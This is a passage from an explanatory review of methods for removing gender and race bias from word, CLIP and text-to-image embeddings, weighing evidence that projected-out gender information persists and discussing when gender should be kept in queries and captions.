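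Making the removed parts resemble each other did little to reduce gender skew on FairFace, which had already fallen to 0.095 without that goal. It helped more with race, where skew fell from 0.528 to 0.492 without the goal and to 0.353 with it.

### Gender that survives removal

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, objected that such methods hide bias rather than remove it. They studied word embeddings from which other researchers had removed a gender direction, leaving only words such as "mother" unchanged. They took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards men and the 500 most towards women, and automatically clustered them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the original lean for 99.9% of the words before the removal and 92.5% after it.

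So little changed because projection removes only a small part of each word's vector. Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have length 1, a cosine of 0.60 with each other and a component of 0.2 each along the gender direction. Projection subtracts 0.2 × 0.2 from their dot product, leaving 0.56, and rescaling the vectors to length 1 brings the cosine to 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

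A classifier trained on 1,000 of the most gendered words also predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the removal. Some of the remaining structure is harmless, since good embeddings should keep words about clothing or sport together. The words that leaned most towards women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those most towards men included "rookie" and "training camp". But the same structure would let a program that screens CVs favour men on the basis of words that never mention gender. Berg and colleagues cite this objection as their reason for not editing embeddings directly.

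The subspace method does much better on a similar test with pictures. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IsoAct*, trained linear classifiers on edited CLIP embeddings of FairFace photographs. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the original embeddings and 1 means the classifier did no better than one trained on shuffled labels. For gender, the subspace method scored 0.82, their own method, which rotates embeddings instead of projecting them, scored 0.43, and SFID scored 0.04. All three kept at least 97% of the original retrieval performance.

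This test is easier than the one that word embeddings failed. The subspace method targets linear classifiers, whereas Gonen and Goldberg used a nonlinear one, which Park and colleagues warn may still recover the attribute. Zhang and colleagues show that the parts their method removes cluster by gender, race and age, but the objection is that what remains may still cluster. These results also cover only images, so they don't show whether edited sentence embeddings would pass.

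The remaining gender information may have little effect on a text search, as the SFID results suggest. It is a bigger risk when a company trains a new model on the embeddings, because that model can learn to use it.

### When gender should stay

Removing gender from an embedding is a mistake when the user's query specifies gender. In the two-number example, projection moves "a female doctor" from (5, −1) to (5, 0), where it matches edited photos of male and female doctors equally well. The retrieval test by Zhao and colleagues could not detect this loss because they had rewritten the captions to be gender-neutral. Some queries also imply a gender without naming one, such as Berg and colleagues' example of "19th century dockworker", which should return mostly men.

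The evidence conflicts on whether image generators still draw the requested gender after their text embeddings are debiased. Lian and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and had people check the pictures for the five prompts with the lowest CLIP scores. The generator drew the requested gender 75.4% of the time with the original text embeddings and 53.4% after plain projection, which is close to chance. When Zhao and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion XL, however, the subspace method reduced the share of pictures with the wrong gender from 2.35% to 0.78%, so the edited embeddings must still have contained information about the requested gender.

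One compromise is to remove only part of the gender information. Lian and colleagues use a formula that balances the remaining gender information against the change to the whole embedding. If the gender part has length 0.2, the formula leaves about 0.077, or 38% of it. With this method, the generator drew the requested gender 74.6% of the time, almost as often as before. For prompts that didn't mention gender, the average share of the more common gender fell from about 84% to 78%, so most of the imbalance remained.

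Captions need a different rule, because the right wording depends on what the picture shows. In *BioPro*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that a caption should mention gender when it is visible and not guess when it isn't. In one of their examples, a captioning model called a skateboarder of unclear gender "a young man". After the edit, it wrote "a person", while its description of a woman on the phone, whose gender was clear, stayed the same.

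They edit the model's combined embedding of a picture and prompt only if the length of its gender part is below a threshold, which they choose by comparing pictures in which the person's gender is clear with pictures in which it isn't. But the gender part can be long even when the person's gender isn't visible. If a model associates skateboards strongly enough with men, a skateboard alone could push a picture over the threshold, and the embedding would go unedited in the cases where the stereotype is strongest.
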